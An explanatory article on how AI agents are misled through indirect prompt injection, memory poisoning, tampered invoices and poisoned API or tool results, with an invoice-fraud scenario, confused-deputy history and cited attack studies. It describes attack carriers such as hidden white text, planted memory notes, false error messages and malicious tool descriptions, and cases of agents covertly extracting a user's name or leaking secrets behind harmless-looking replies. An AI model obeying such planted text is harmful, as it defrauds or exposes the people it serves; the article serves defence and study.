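# Memory poisoning, tampered documents and poisoned API responses: how AI agents are misled without a break-in

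## How an agent's reading becomes action, and what a conventional breach is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and acting again until it has finished a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine paperwork. An agent chooses its next action based on what it has read so far, and much of that material comes from people and firms its owner does not control, through web pages, emails and online services. Anyone who can alter this material may be able to steer the agent into a harmful action without stealing a password, running malicious code or exceeding a permission.

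In the security literature, indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store a false or hostile entry that affects its later sessions. Planted content can also do harm by stating something untrue, even if it contains no instructions.

### One turn of the loop

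For example, a firm's accounts department might run an agent with four tools. The agent can open files in the invoice mailbox, query a supplier-lookup service for bank details, make payments, and read and write its own notes. On a Monday, a clerk asks it to pay the supplier invoices due that week, one of which is for 18,400 euros.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with their descriptions, facts about the working environment and, at the end, the user's message. Each message has a role that determines its priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The whole prompt must fit into the context window, the stretch of text the model reads at each step.

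The model then either writes a final reply or asks for a tool call. Here it asks to open the invoice. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments, ordinary software carries out the operation, and the output comes back as a tool result. In Anthropic's interface, when the customer's own software runs the tool, the result is sent in a message with the user role, inside a block marked as tool output. The text of the invoice and the clerk's request therefore both reach the model in user messages, distinguished by a label.

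The software adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Bolin points out that the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so earlier material remains in the context window. When the model generates the payment request, that window contains the clerk's request, the invoice text, the lookup service's reply and the model's previous tool calls. The payment request consists of an amount and an account number. The payment software confirms that the agent is allowed to pay that amount, then makes the payment. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the clerk instead of calling another tool. The agent may also save a note for next time, such as that this supplier prefers payment by the fifteenth.

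A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. Compaction can remove a document's wording but keep the conclusion the agent drew from it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the central step as a formula:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

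At each step *t*, the model *f* samples an action *a* based on the user's prompt *p*, the memory *M*, and the trajectory *Tr* of all earlier actions and the observations that followed them. An attacker who can change an observation or a memory record can therefore change which actions are likely without altering the model or the user's request.

### What retrieval and memory add

An agent often needs more text than fits into its context window. Retrieval means searching a document collection and placing the best matches in the window. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe the usual method in *SoK*, a systematization of research on how attackers reach agents: a program converts the query into a vector, finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors, and appends those passages to what the model reads. The accounts agent might search the contract archive in this way for a supplier's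 payment terms. Because the search ranks passages by similarity to the query, without checking truth or authorship, it can select a planted document as readily as a genuine one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore count the indexing software and the stores for a company's own collection among the parts whose compromise undermines the whole system.

Persistent memory consists of notes, preferences, records or procedures that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an agent with this memory as working in a loop of retrieving, planning, acting and writing, with a separate short-term memory for the current session. *MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for tracking where memories come from, models an agent that saves an entry either because the user asked for it or because the agent judged an observation worth keeping.

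Commercial products work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps memories as files that the customer's own software stores. When a developer switches the tool on, the interface adds an instruction to the system prompt for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The contents come back as a tool result, so a line from three weeks ago can reach the model before the first invoice does. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory moved away from explicit requests. In 2024 the system relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn memories from past conversations without such a request, and the 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process. Users can review and correct a summary of the result, but OpenAI's help pages warn that deleting a chat does not necessarily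 delete a saved memory that came from it.

The two components overlap. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude uses retrieval to search a user's past chats, and the searches appear as tool calls. Whatever the route, the text ends up in the model's input. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, describes this input as a single flattened sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and argues that a model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from.

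### The breach-based model of security

Conventional computer security starts with assets. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the term for applications, support systems, equipment and personnel. A boundary separates the assets from outsiders. Inside it, every person and program has an identity with permissions. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines an access control list as a register of the users, machines and processes permitted to use a resource and the types of access each may have. The mechanisms that enforce the list are meant to detect and deny unauthorized access and to permit authorized access.

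In this model, an intrusion is an event, which NIST defines as one in which an intruder gains, or attempts to gain, access to a system without authorization. Such events leave traces, and CISA's glossary defines an attack signature as a specific sequence of events that indicates an attempt at unauthorized access. Security teams therefore watch for logins from unlikely places, requests beyond a user's rights and files that match known malicious code.

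The model fits the breaches that most companies have had. Verizon's annual survey of data breaches (2026) found that 31 percent began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the survey's 19 years. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) puts stolen credentials at 13 percent. The survey covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Both routes give an intruder unauthorized access to a system.

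Official definitions of intrusion and incident are broader than the way the terms are used in practice. NIST's entry also defines intrusion more broadly, as any attempt to damage a resource's integrity, expose its confidential contents or make it unavailable, and its definition of an incident includes violations of security policy. A payment diverted by a fraudster would plausibly qualify under either, but definitions this broad don't specify what a monitoring program should detect. Breach statistics can also miss such a payment, because it may not disclose any data. Verizon's 2025 survey counted an incident as a breach only if data was confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorized party, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

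Security teams are already familiar with deception. Help Net Security notes that pretexting, in which an attacker invents a scenario to get information or access from a person, has become a more common way into company networks. In those attacks, the intruder still has to enter the network after deceiving an employee, which gives defenders a second chance to notice him. An attacker who misleads an agent may never need to enter the network, so defenders may not get that second chance.

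Siu and colleagues explain the limits of relying on permissions alone. Their framework includes a permission graph, which they say corresponds directly to ordinary access control, where user A may reach A's calendar but not B's. They observe that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. An order to delete a certain file or pay 18,400 euros reads the same in both cases. In their threat model, they assume that login systems and access controls are in place, but allow that these may be insufficient against threats that exploit how an agent interprets instructions.

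In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. Every tool result crosses the agent-tool boundary legitimately. The basic failure there, they write, is that the system treats returned content as a trusted instruction. A firewall around the company's network cannot detect that step.

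### An invoice paid into the wrong account

Suppose the accounts agent pays the 18,400 euros into a fraudster's account. This could happen in at least three ways.

In the hidden-text case, the invoice is a PDF whose visible page looks correct. It also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to pay into a different account. The file-reading tool extracts this instruction along with the rest of the text, so the agent reads it too.

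In the false-lookup case, the invoice is genuine. The agent queries the supplier-lookup service for the bank details, as a careful clerk would, and the service returns a false account number in a reply that contains no instruction.

In the stored-note case, the agent read an email three weeks ago claiming that the supplier had changed banks, and it saved the claim in its notes. On Monday it checks its notes before opening the invoice and assumes the bank details in the note are current.

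| Route | Login records | Permission checks | Malware scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the invoice | The clerk and the agent sign in as usual; the sender of the invoice never logs in | The agent may read the mailbox and may pay this sum, so both actions pass | The PDF holds text and no malicious code, so it passes |
| False number from the lookup service | The clerk and the agent sign in as usual, and the agent uses its valid key for the service | The agent may query the service and may pay this sum, so both actions pass | The reply is a short data record with no code in it |
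| Note stored three weeks earlier | Ordinary sign-ins on both dates | The agent may write notes, read them and pay this sum, so all three actions pass | The note is a line of text with no code in it |

These entries follow from the example's assumptions that the payment limit is above 18,400 euros and that the fraudster puts no code in the invoice. A scanner that searched for invisible type could flag the hidden text, but it would have no reason to flag a false account number in a well-formed record, since false and true numbers look alike. Phoning the supplier before any payment into an unfamiliar account could stop the fraud in every version, but that is a bookkeeping control, not part of an intrusion-detection system.

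The three routes leave different evidence for an investigator. The hidden text is still in the PDF. The false API reply survives only if the firm keeps a transcript of the agent's tool calls, because the service may have since corrected its record. The note is still in the agent's memory store, but the email that led to it may be gone, and the agent wrote the note in a session unrelated to this invoice.

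### What the attacker has to control

These attacks require powers that vary a good deal, but published threat models often group them together. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's class of "malicious content provider", for example, covers a website's author, the owner of a poisoned PDF and an outside service that returns crafted responses. All three influence the agent indirectly, but they differ in how hard their power is to acquire and how much control it gives.

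Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker who uses one has to wait for an agent to find it. An accounts agent that doesn't browse the web won't find it.

An attacker needs only an email to deliver the invoice with hidden text to a chosen target, or to plant the note if the target's agent turns what it reads into memories. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) assumes similarly modest means for an attack on memory. Its attacker gets the agent to store instructions or preferences about how to act through one or a few turns of ordinary interaction, without using a malicious tool or breaching any privilege boundary.

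An attacker can submit a record that a service later returns by filling in a form on a supplier portal, a support desk or a customer review page. The service works as designed and returns what was typed. If the supplier-lookup service accepts new bank details without verifying them, this access is enough to produce the false lookup. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that fall into endless repetition, assumes an attacker with this kind of access. He can supply documents, web addresses, issue reports and tickets, but he cannot modify the agent's code, configuration or trusted tools.

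An attacker who runs the service has the most control. He can answer correctly for months and then falsify a single reply, or lie to only one customer. He also writes the tool description that the model reads before using the tool. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the "rug pull", in which a server that customers already trust silently swaps a harmless tool definition for a malicious one, and notes that many clients never recheck the definition. An outsider can gain the same control by breaking into an honest service. This is a conventional intrusion, but it happens in another company's systems, and the firm that loses the money may have no access to that company's logs.

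These differences in access affect how experimental results should be read. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write memory records or influence tool outputs but cannot change the system prompt. If an experiment starts with the attacker's record already in the store, its attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) doesn't account for the work of getting the record there. That step may be the hardest part for an attacker who can only send email.

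### Three views of what went wrong

On one view, the fault is that the agent had too much authority. It is a confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use its legitimate authority on his behalf. On a second view, the fault is in the model, which fails to separate instructions from data and so obeys the invoice as if the clerk had written it. This failure is what makes indirect prompt injection possible. On a third view, the problem is false evidence, and an agent that obeyed only its user and had sensible permissions could still have paid the 18,400 euros to the wrong account.

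## The view that this is an old failure of access control

Many security engineers see little new in these attacks. In their view, the software that carries out the agent's actions fails to check whether the outsider had any right to request them. The security firm Quarkslab writes in a blog post that the problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, place the weakness in how authority is structured rather than in the malicious text. They argue that the severity of an attack depends on how much authority the agent holds when it reads the text, regardless of its wording.

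Quarkslab built a medical assistant to illustrate this view. A tester logged in as one patient, asked for another patient's records and got them, because the tool fetched the records for whatever patient number the model supplied. A stricter system prompt stopped the direct request, but not an instruction hidden in a comment in a web file that the tester submitted. Quarkslab then changed the tool to check the requested number against that of the logged-in patient, and the attack failed even with the original weak prompt. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how easily a current model would follow the hidden instruction. Holders of this view prefer the change to the tool because it works regardless of the model.

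### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the engineers had the compiler write to a file called STAT in SYSX and gave it permission to write files in that directory.

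The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Banning the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. The debugging code was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its license.

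He attributes the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from the license, and it could not tell the operating system which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

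Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would never handle a file name. The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* gives a version for Unix-like systems, in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. A user who can't open BILL then can't direct the compiler to it.

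The parts of the story correspond to parts of an agent as follows.

| | The compiler | An agent that reads a hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from the person it serves | To write files that the user may write | To pay the bills that the clerk asked it to pay |
| Standing authority | A license to write anywhere in SYSX | A credential that works for payments to any account |
| What the outsider supplies | The name BILL, in a field for file names | An instruction, in a document meant as information |
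| The check that passes | May the compiler write in SYSX? | May the agent pay this sum? |
| The check that is missing | May this user write to BILL? | May the invoice's sender choose the account? |

The invoice case only partly matches Hardy's story. The person who runs Hardy's compiler also supplies the bad file name, whereas the clerk is honest and a third party causes the trouble. Siu and colleagues therefore use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks by a logged-in user who lacks a permission that the agent has, such as an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. They treat indirect prompt injection, compromised tools and memory poisoning as separate attacks. Quarkslab's first test meets their definition, but the invoice case doesn't, because the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers.

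*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a broader definition with four conditions: a party U lacks a privilege, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises the privilege as a result. The invoice's sender can be U, and the hidden instruction is the request. A false reply from a supplier-lookup service is harder to fit to this definition, because it meets the other three conditions but contains only a number, not a request.

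### Why every call passes its check

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which belongs to a program rather than to a particular task, so the program can use it for any purpose. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the resulting error as confusing the authority to act with the choice of what to act on.

An agent's logins and keys usually work like the license. Surapani and colleagues give the example of OAuth, the standard way to give one program access to an account in another. An OAuth permission to read files doesn't record which task the files are for, who may receive their contents or when the task ends. The token may still be valid after the work that justified it ends. The service that receives the agent's call can authenticate the agent, but it can't detect that a sentence in an email prompted the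 call.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for the missing check in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before carrying out the call. A format check can confirm that an account number is well formed, but not that it belongs to the merchant.

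To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the change went through on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a filter that compares the account with a list of verified ones, blocked the same call. It also stopped all 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal. These results come from a single independent researcher testing their own tool. Developers can add such checks to any of the three toolkits themselves. The protection requires a list that no model output can influence, and Mellafe Zuvic explicitly leaves out attacks that corrupt the list.

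*Silent Egress* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay, supports enforcing limits outside the model. They put instructions in web pages that an agent's software fetched automatically, and measured how often the agent sent a secret to the attacker's server. Without defenses, it did so in all 30 runs of one setup. A system prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to two-thirds of runs, and labels marking the page as untrusted data made no difference. With a list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to send the secret every time but never succeeded.

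The comparison somewhat favors the domain list, because the attacker's server was not on it. Lan and colleagues note that a real attacker could send the data through a compromised but permitted site. They placed the secret directly in the context window of one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. A better-trained model might have obeyed less often.

### Five assumptions about a breach

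The breach-based model of security assumes that an attacker must cross a boundary, but poisoned content comes in through a channel that the company opened on purpose. Surapani and colleagues suggest drawing two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from. A mailbox appears in both, because the agent needs permission to use it and it supplies text from strangers. Access rules for the mailbox cover only its place in the first graph.

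The model also assumes that the attacker needs somebody's identity. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a 2026 commentary, the engineer Nik Kale imagines an agent that summarizes a PDF with hidden instructions, then uses genuine credentials to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. "Nobody asked for any of it," Kale writes. Existing controls establish who the agent is, what it can access and whose authority it is using, but not whether the user requested the action. Kale proposes that software outside the AI model sign a record of the request and the declared operation, and that each tool refuse operations that don't match. This would block the change of email address. Whether it would block other attacks depends on how detailed the record is, since "pay the invoices" matches a payment to any account.

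Breach investigators look for the moment of compromise so they can date the damage and choose a backup to restore. Even Hardy's case has no clear moment of compromise. The engineers granted the license on one day and the user typed the file name on another, and both acts were permitted. Memory poisoning spreads the events out further, since the attacker plants the poisoned memory in one session and the harm occurs in another.

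The last step of an investigation is to find the trace. In tests by Lan and colleagues, an agent leaked data in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95 percent of those its answer to the user looked harmless. Network traffic still recorded the leaks, and in 120 control runs with harmless pages the agent sent no requests to the attacker's server. The trace is therefore in the agent's tool calls and outgoing requests, and a team that reviews only logins and chat replies will miss it.

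Finally, malware scanners and many other defenses rely on a distinction between code and data. Security engineers have seen this distinction fail before and have mostly fixed those failures, so the older cases are a natural place to look for a remedy.

### SQL injection and its cure

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into a template. If that text contains the right punctuation, the database runs part of it as a new command. A parameterized query prevents this by fixing the structure of the command first and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value.

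*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats SQL injection and prompt injection as the same failure, in which one channel carries both control and data with no structural boundary between them. It lists parameterized queries as the fix for SQL injection and leaves the fix for prompt injection open. Simon Willison drew the same parallel when he named prompt injection in 2022.

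The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine already distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to prefer its user's instructions, or marking passages as data, adds a distinction that the model does not make on its own. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

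The argument explains why nobody can write a parser that solves the problem. It doesn't establish how far training can reduce the failure rate, and David C accepts that some techniques make attacks harder. But access control normally relies on rules that hold every time. If a model obeys one hidden instruction in a thousand, an attacker who can send a thousand emails has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

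Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by making the database treat input, such as an account number, as a value, but they can't ensure that the number is correct. An exact equivalent for language models would protect an agent from a hidden instruction but not from a false account number.

The model can also reintroduce the old vulnerability. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a visitor's request into SQL and run it. The visitor can ask in plain language for something destructive, and the model writes the command. Parameterized queries offer little protection because the model writes the structure of the query. In the case described, the chatbot had permission to run any kind of statement on every table. A database account that could only read a few tables would have limited the damage, whatever the model wrote.

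### Stored scripts and supply chains

Stored cross-site scripting is a closer match for poisoned records and memories. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, the website saves it, and the browsers of later visitors run it with those visitors' access to the site. A hostile note in an agent's memory works similarly, since the attacker plants it once and it takes effect later with somebody else's authority. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by encoding saved text so that browsers display it instead of running it. David C groups cross-site scripting with SQL injection because browsers also handle instructions and data differently. But an agent reads a saved note for its meaning, so a developer can't encode the note to make it harmless and keep it useful.

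The comparison with supply-chain attacks, in which a trusted supplier delivers a corrupted component, fits an agent's tools but not the results they return. Surapani and colleagues argue that companies should treat tool registries and servers as trust boundaries. They recommend tying each tool to a version and a cryptographic hash of its definition, and checking again when either changes, to catch definitions that change after a customer has approved the tool. This is standard practice for software packages, and it works because the customer can fix in advance what the component should look like. Nobody can do the same for a tool's results, because an agent queries a service to learn something it doesn't yet know.

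Mellafe Zuvic points out that a model corrupted before delivery and a sound model misled by an email can both propose a payment to the same wrong account. A check on the account number stops the payment in either case, and nobody needs to find out why the model proposed it.

### Whose boundary was crossed

Some poisoned tool results do follow a real break-in. *ToolJack* (2026), the security firm Preamble's account of its own research, describes an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. The application can communicate with a Chrome extension through a relay server. The attack starts with a hostile program already running under the user's account. The program copies a session token, which the relay accepts from any device, and then displaces the real extension. From then on, the attacker answers Claude's requests for the browser's contents.

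In one test the user had four tabs open, and Claude reported only two, both invented. It then summarized made-up pages as though they came from real websites. Preamble also tried dozens of times to get Claude to run commands on the machine, and Claude refused each time. The refusals are weaker evidence than the false summaries, because the firm tested a single product with a limited set of attacks, while one false summary is enough to show that such summaries are possible.

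Anthropic judged the ToolJack attack to be outside its threat model, because someone with that much access to a computer can already read files and record keystrokes. Preamble calls this position reasonable. ToolJack shows what an intruder can do with an agent's tool results, but it uses malicious code and a stolen credential, so it isn't an example of misleading an agent without a break-in.

Saying there was "no intrusion" describes only a particular party's systems. In ToolJack, the intrusion happens on the user's computer, while the relay receives a valid token and the model receives results in the usual format. Similarly, a company that queries a supplier-lookup service receives the same false number whether someone broke into the provider or submitted a dishonest entry through its web form.

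Preamble recommends that tools sign their results cryptographically. Signatures could expose an impostor who has taken the extension's place, but they wouldn't expose the malicious entry in a lookup service, because the service would sign it along with all the others.

### Whether the old concept still helps

A skeptic could still object that "confused deputy" explains nothing when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's compiler wrote files for two known purposes, and a programmer could specify which authority each one needed. In an agent, a single model produces every tool call from the same mixed text. Surapani and colleagues think the concept is the clearest way available to understand the problem, but they acknowledge that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, that its authority comes from several parties at once, and that the hostile request arrives as content. Lan and colleagues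 add that the agent is uncertain about what its one user meant, whereas the compiler mixed up the parties it was serving. David C goes further, calling language models an "inherently confusable deputy" whose confusion no repair will remove.

Those who hold this view can reply that Hardy's solution took away the authority the compiler could misuse, without requiring the compiler to judge better, and that the same step can be applied to agents. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a version of this in *DelegateGuard*. Each agent holds capabilities that specify a purpose, the kinds of data it may move and the permitted destinations. An agent can pass a narrower capability to a helper but never a broader one, and software outside the model checks each action. In 45 test cases with planted instructions, one open model proposed what the attacker wanted 42 times and another did so 44 times,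 and the software blocked every one of these actions.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, it can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. They conclude that capabilities need to be combined with controls on content.

David C recommends a simple rule, which emerged from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the accounts agent could not pay anyone after reading an invoice, since a supplier has no right to make payments from the firm's account. The firm would need a separate component to make payments, with a narrow capability such as paying a particular supplier, at a particular account, up to a set sum. That would defeat the hidden instruction as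 long as the account number came from a reliable record. If it came from the lookup service's false reply, the capability would authorize the fraudulent payment.

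## The view that the model must learn to tell instructions from data

Supporters of the access-control view assume that a model can be fooled, and they limit what an agent can do when it is. Researchers at the companies that build the models have also tried to make them harder to fool. They think a better-trained model would have read the sentence hidden in the invoice and still paid the supplier.

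### Why a sentence in an invoice can act as a command

The software around a model joins all the text into one sequence, adding special tokens to mark where each system message, user message or tool result begins and ends. These markers affect the output only as far as training has taught the model to use them, and nothing else stops a sentence in a tool result from working as a command.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a model that gives all text the same authority to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, which gives it full control of the machine. Because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, a planted instruction makes the action the attacker wants more likely.

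*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. The Edge browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers put instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display. One set of instructions told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. Bing Chat asked friendly questions about the user's plans and job. When the researcher playing the user gave a name, the chatbot offered a link with a scrambled version of the name in the address. Bing Chat normally ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to defeat the model's safety training), but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

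The researchers also built a mock email assistant on GPT-4. An injected email made it look up the user's contacts and forward the injection to them, so the attack could spread from one assistant to another. These were individual demonstrations on models that are now obsolete, and the mock assistant read only material that the researchers had prepared. They showed that such attacks were possible, but they don't show how often the attacks work today.

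### What carries the instruction

An attacker can publish a web page and use search-engine tricks to get an agent to find it. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who persuade users to paste the instruction in themselves, for example by adding it to text people copy from a website. In tests on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, the researchers hid instructions in the comments of a software package. This worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

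Attackers can use email to target a specific person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists ordinary personnel tasks. Further down, it claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, blunt commands have become less effective as models have improved, so attackers have adopted methods that con artists use on people.

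Stored documents and the results of other tools can also carry instructions. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted attacks into the last tool result of 200 recorded tasks. GPT-4o leaked user information in 86 percent of cases, but abandoned its task for the attacker's in only 26 percent. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model resisted attempts to replace its task better than the 7-billion-parameter one did, but it more often altered its answer as the attacker wanted, in 37 percent of cases compared with 28 percent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones that resemble a normal request. They tested models from 2024 and earlier and used GPT-4o-mini to judge success, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

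Attackers can also disguise a tool result as an error message, with instructions for the agent to perform some other action before it can get the data it requested. The disguise works because real error messages often include instructions for what the caller should change.

Tool descriptions reach the model even earlier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent's software retrieve from a server a list of the tools it offers, what they do and how to call them. The software then puts the tools' names and descriptions into the system prompt, so an attacker who runs a server can place an instruction there.

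Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several of these carriers in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They connected ten models to working tools, some benign and some malicious, then checked the workspace to see whether the attacker's action, such as changing a file, had happened. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Where the attacker's instruction sits | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Average of ten models |
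|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a tool's description | 2.6 | 66.9 | 48.9 | 20.2 |
| In a tool result that claims to come from the user | 91.8 | 46.9 | 0.3 | 45.7 |
| In a false error message | 64.9 | 65.9 | 1.3 | 39.2 |
| In a document that an honest tool retrieves | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a false user message or a false error, but it followed about half the instructions in tool descriptions. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to trust the system prompt most and tool results least, and the descriptions are in the system prompt. But where the text appears can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 followed 30 percent of the instructions in retrieved documents, which also arrive as tool results. Every rate for retrieved documents is a multiple of five percent, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues had few such cases.

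They conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because a model also needs skill with tools to carry out an attack. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern well. Across all attack types, it completed 84 percent of its users' tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 37 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86 percent, and attacks on it succeeded 61 percent of the time. Two models can therefore be about equally capable but differ a lot in which instructions they obey. The first three rows assume that the user has already connected the agent to a malicious server, which many attackers could not arrange.

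### The case for training

People learn to read an order without obeying it. A clerk who opens a letter telling her to wire money to a stranger understands the sentence but treats it as a fact about the letter. Her employer's instructions don't reach her through a separate channel, but she can tell the difference because she has learned who may give her orders and about what.

This is the best answer to the claim by David C of the NCSC that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The clerk has no such boundary either, and companies still trust her with the mail. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee, though it adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. People do fall for fraudulent letters, so the comparison suggests at most that a model could reach a low error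 rate.

OpenAI has written the ranking of sources into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says each policy and instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to settle conflicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the first version, published in 2024, that the model must by default treat instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information.

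### How a model learns to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They then generated two kinds of training examples. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

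For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues used a second model as the attacker. It inserted instructions into search results and earned a reward whenever the first model followed them. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the insertion. They deliberately left other tools out of the training, but the model still became more resistant to instructions planted in those tools' results. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now old, but later work at OpenAI follows the same approach.

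Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking more precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that the source at rank *i* would accept, starting from the highest rank. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Each source can narrow the choices left by the sources above it, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no choices. This works well when a system message says never to reveal a PIN and a user asks for it.

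The invoice is a harder case because the clerk asked the agent to pay the invoices without naming an account. An instruction in the invoice to use a particular account is compatible with the clerk's literal request, so the formula would allow it. The model can detect a conflict only if it works out that the clerk meant the supplier's own account. Wallace and colleagues avoided this difficulty with a stricter rule, under which the model ignored every instruction it found while browsing or using a tool.

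OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why simply rewarding the right behavior can go wrong. A model may fail because the task was too hard, and such a failure shows nothing about how it ranks sources. A second model acting as judge can make mistakes. The model in training may also learn to refuse everything suspicious because that earns a high score.

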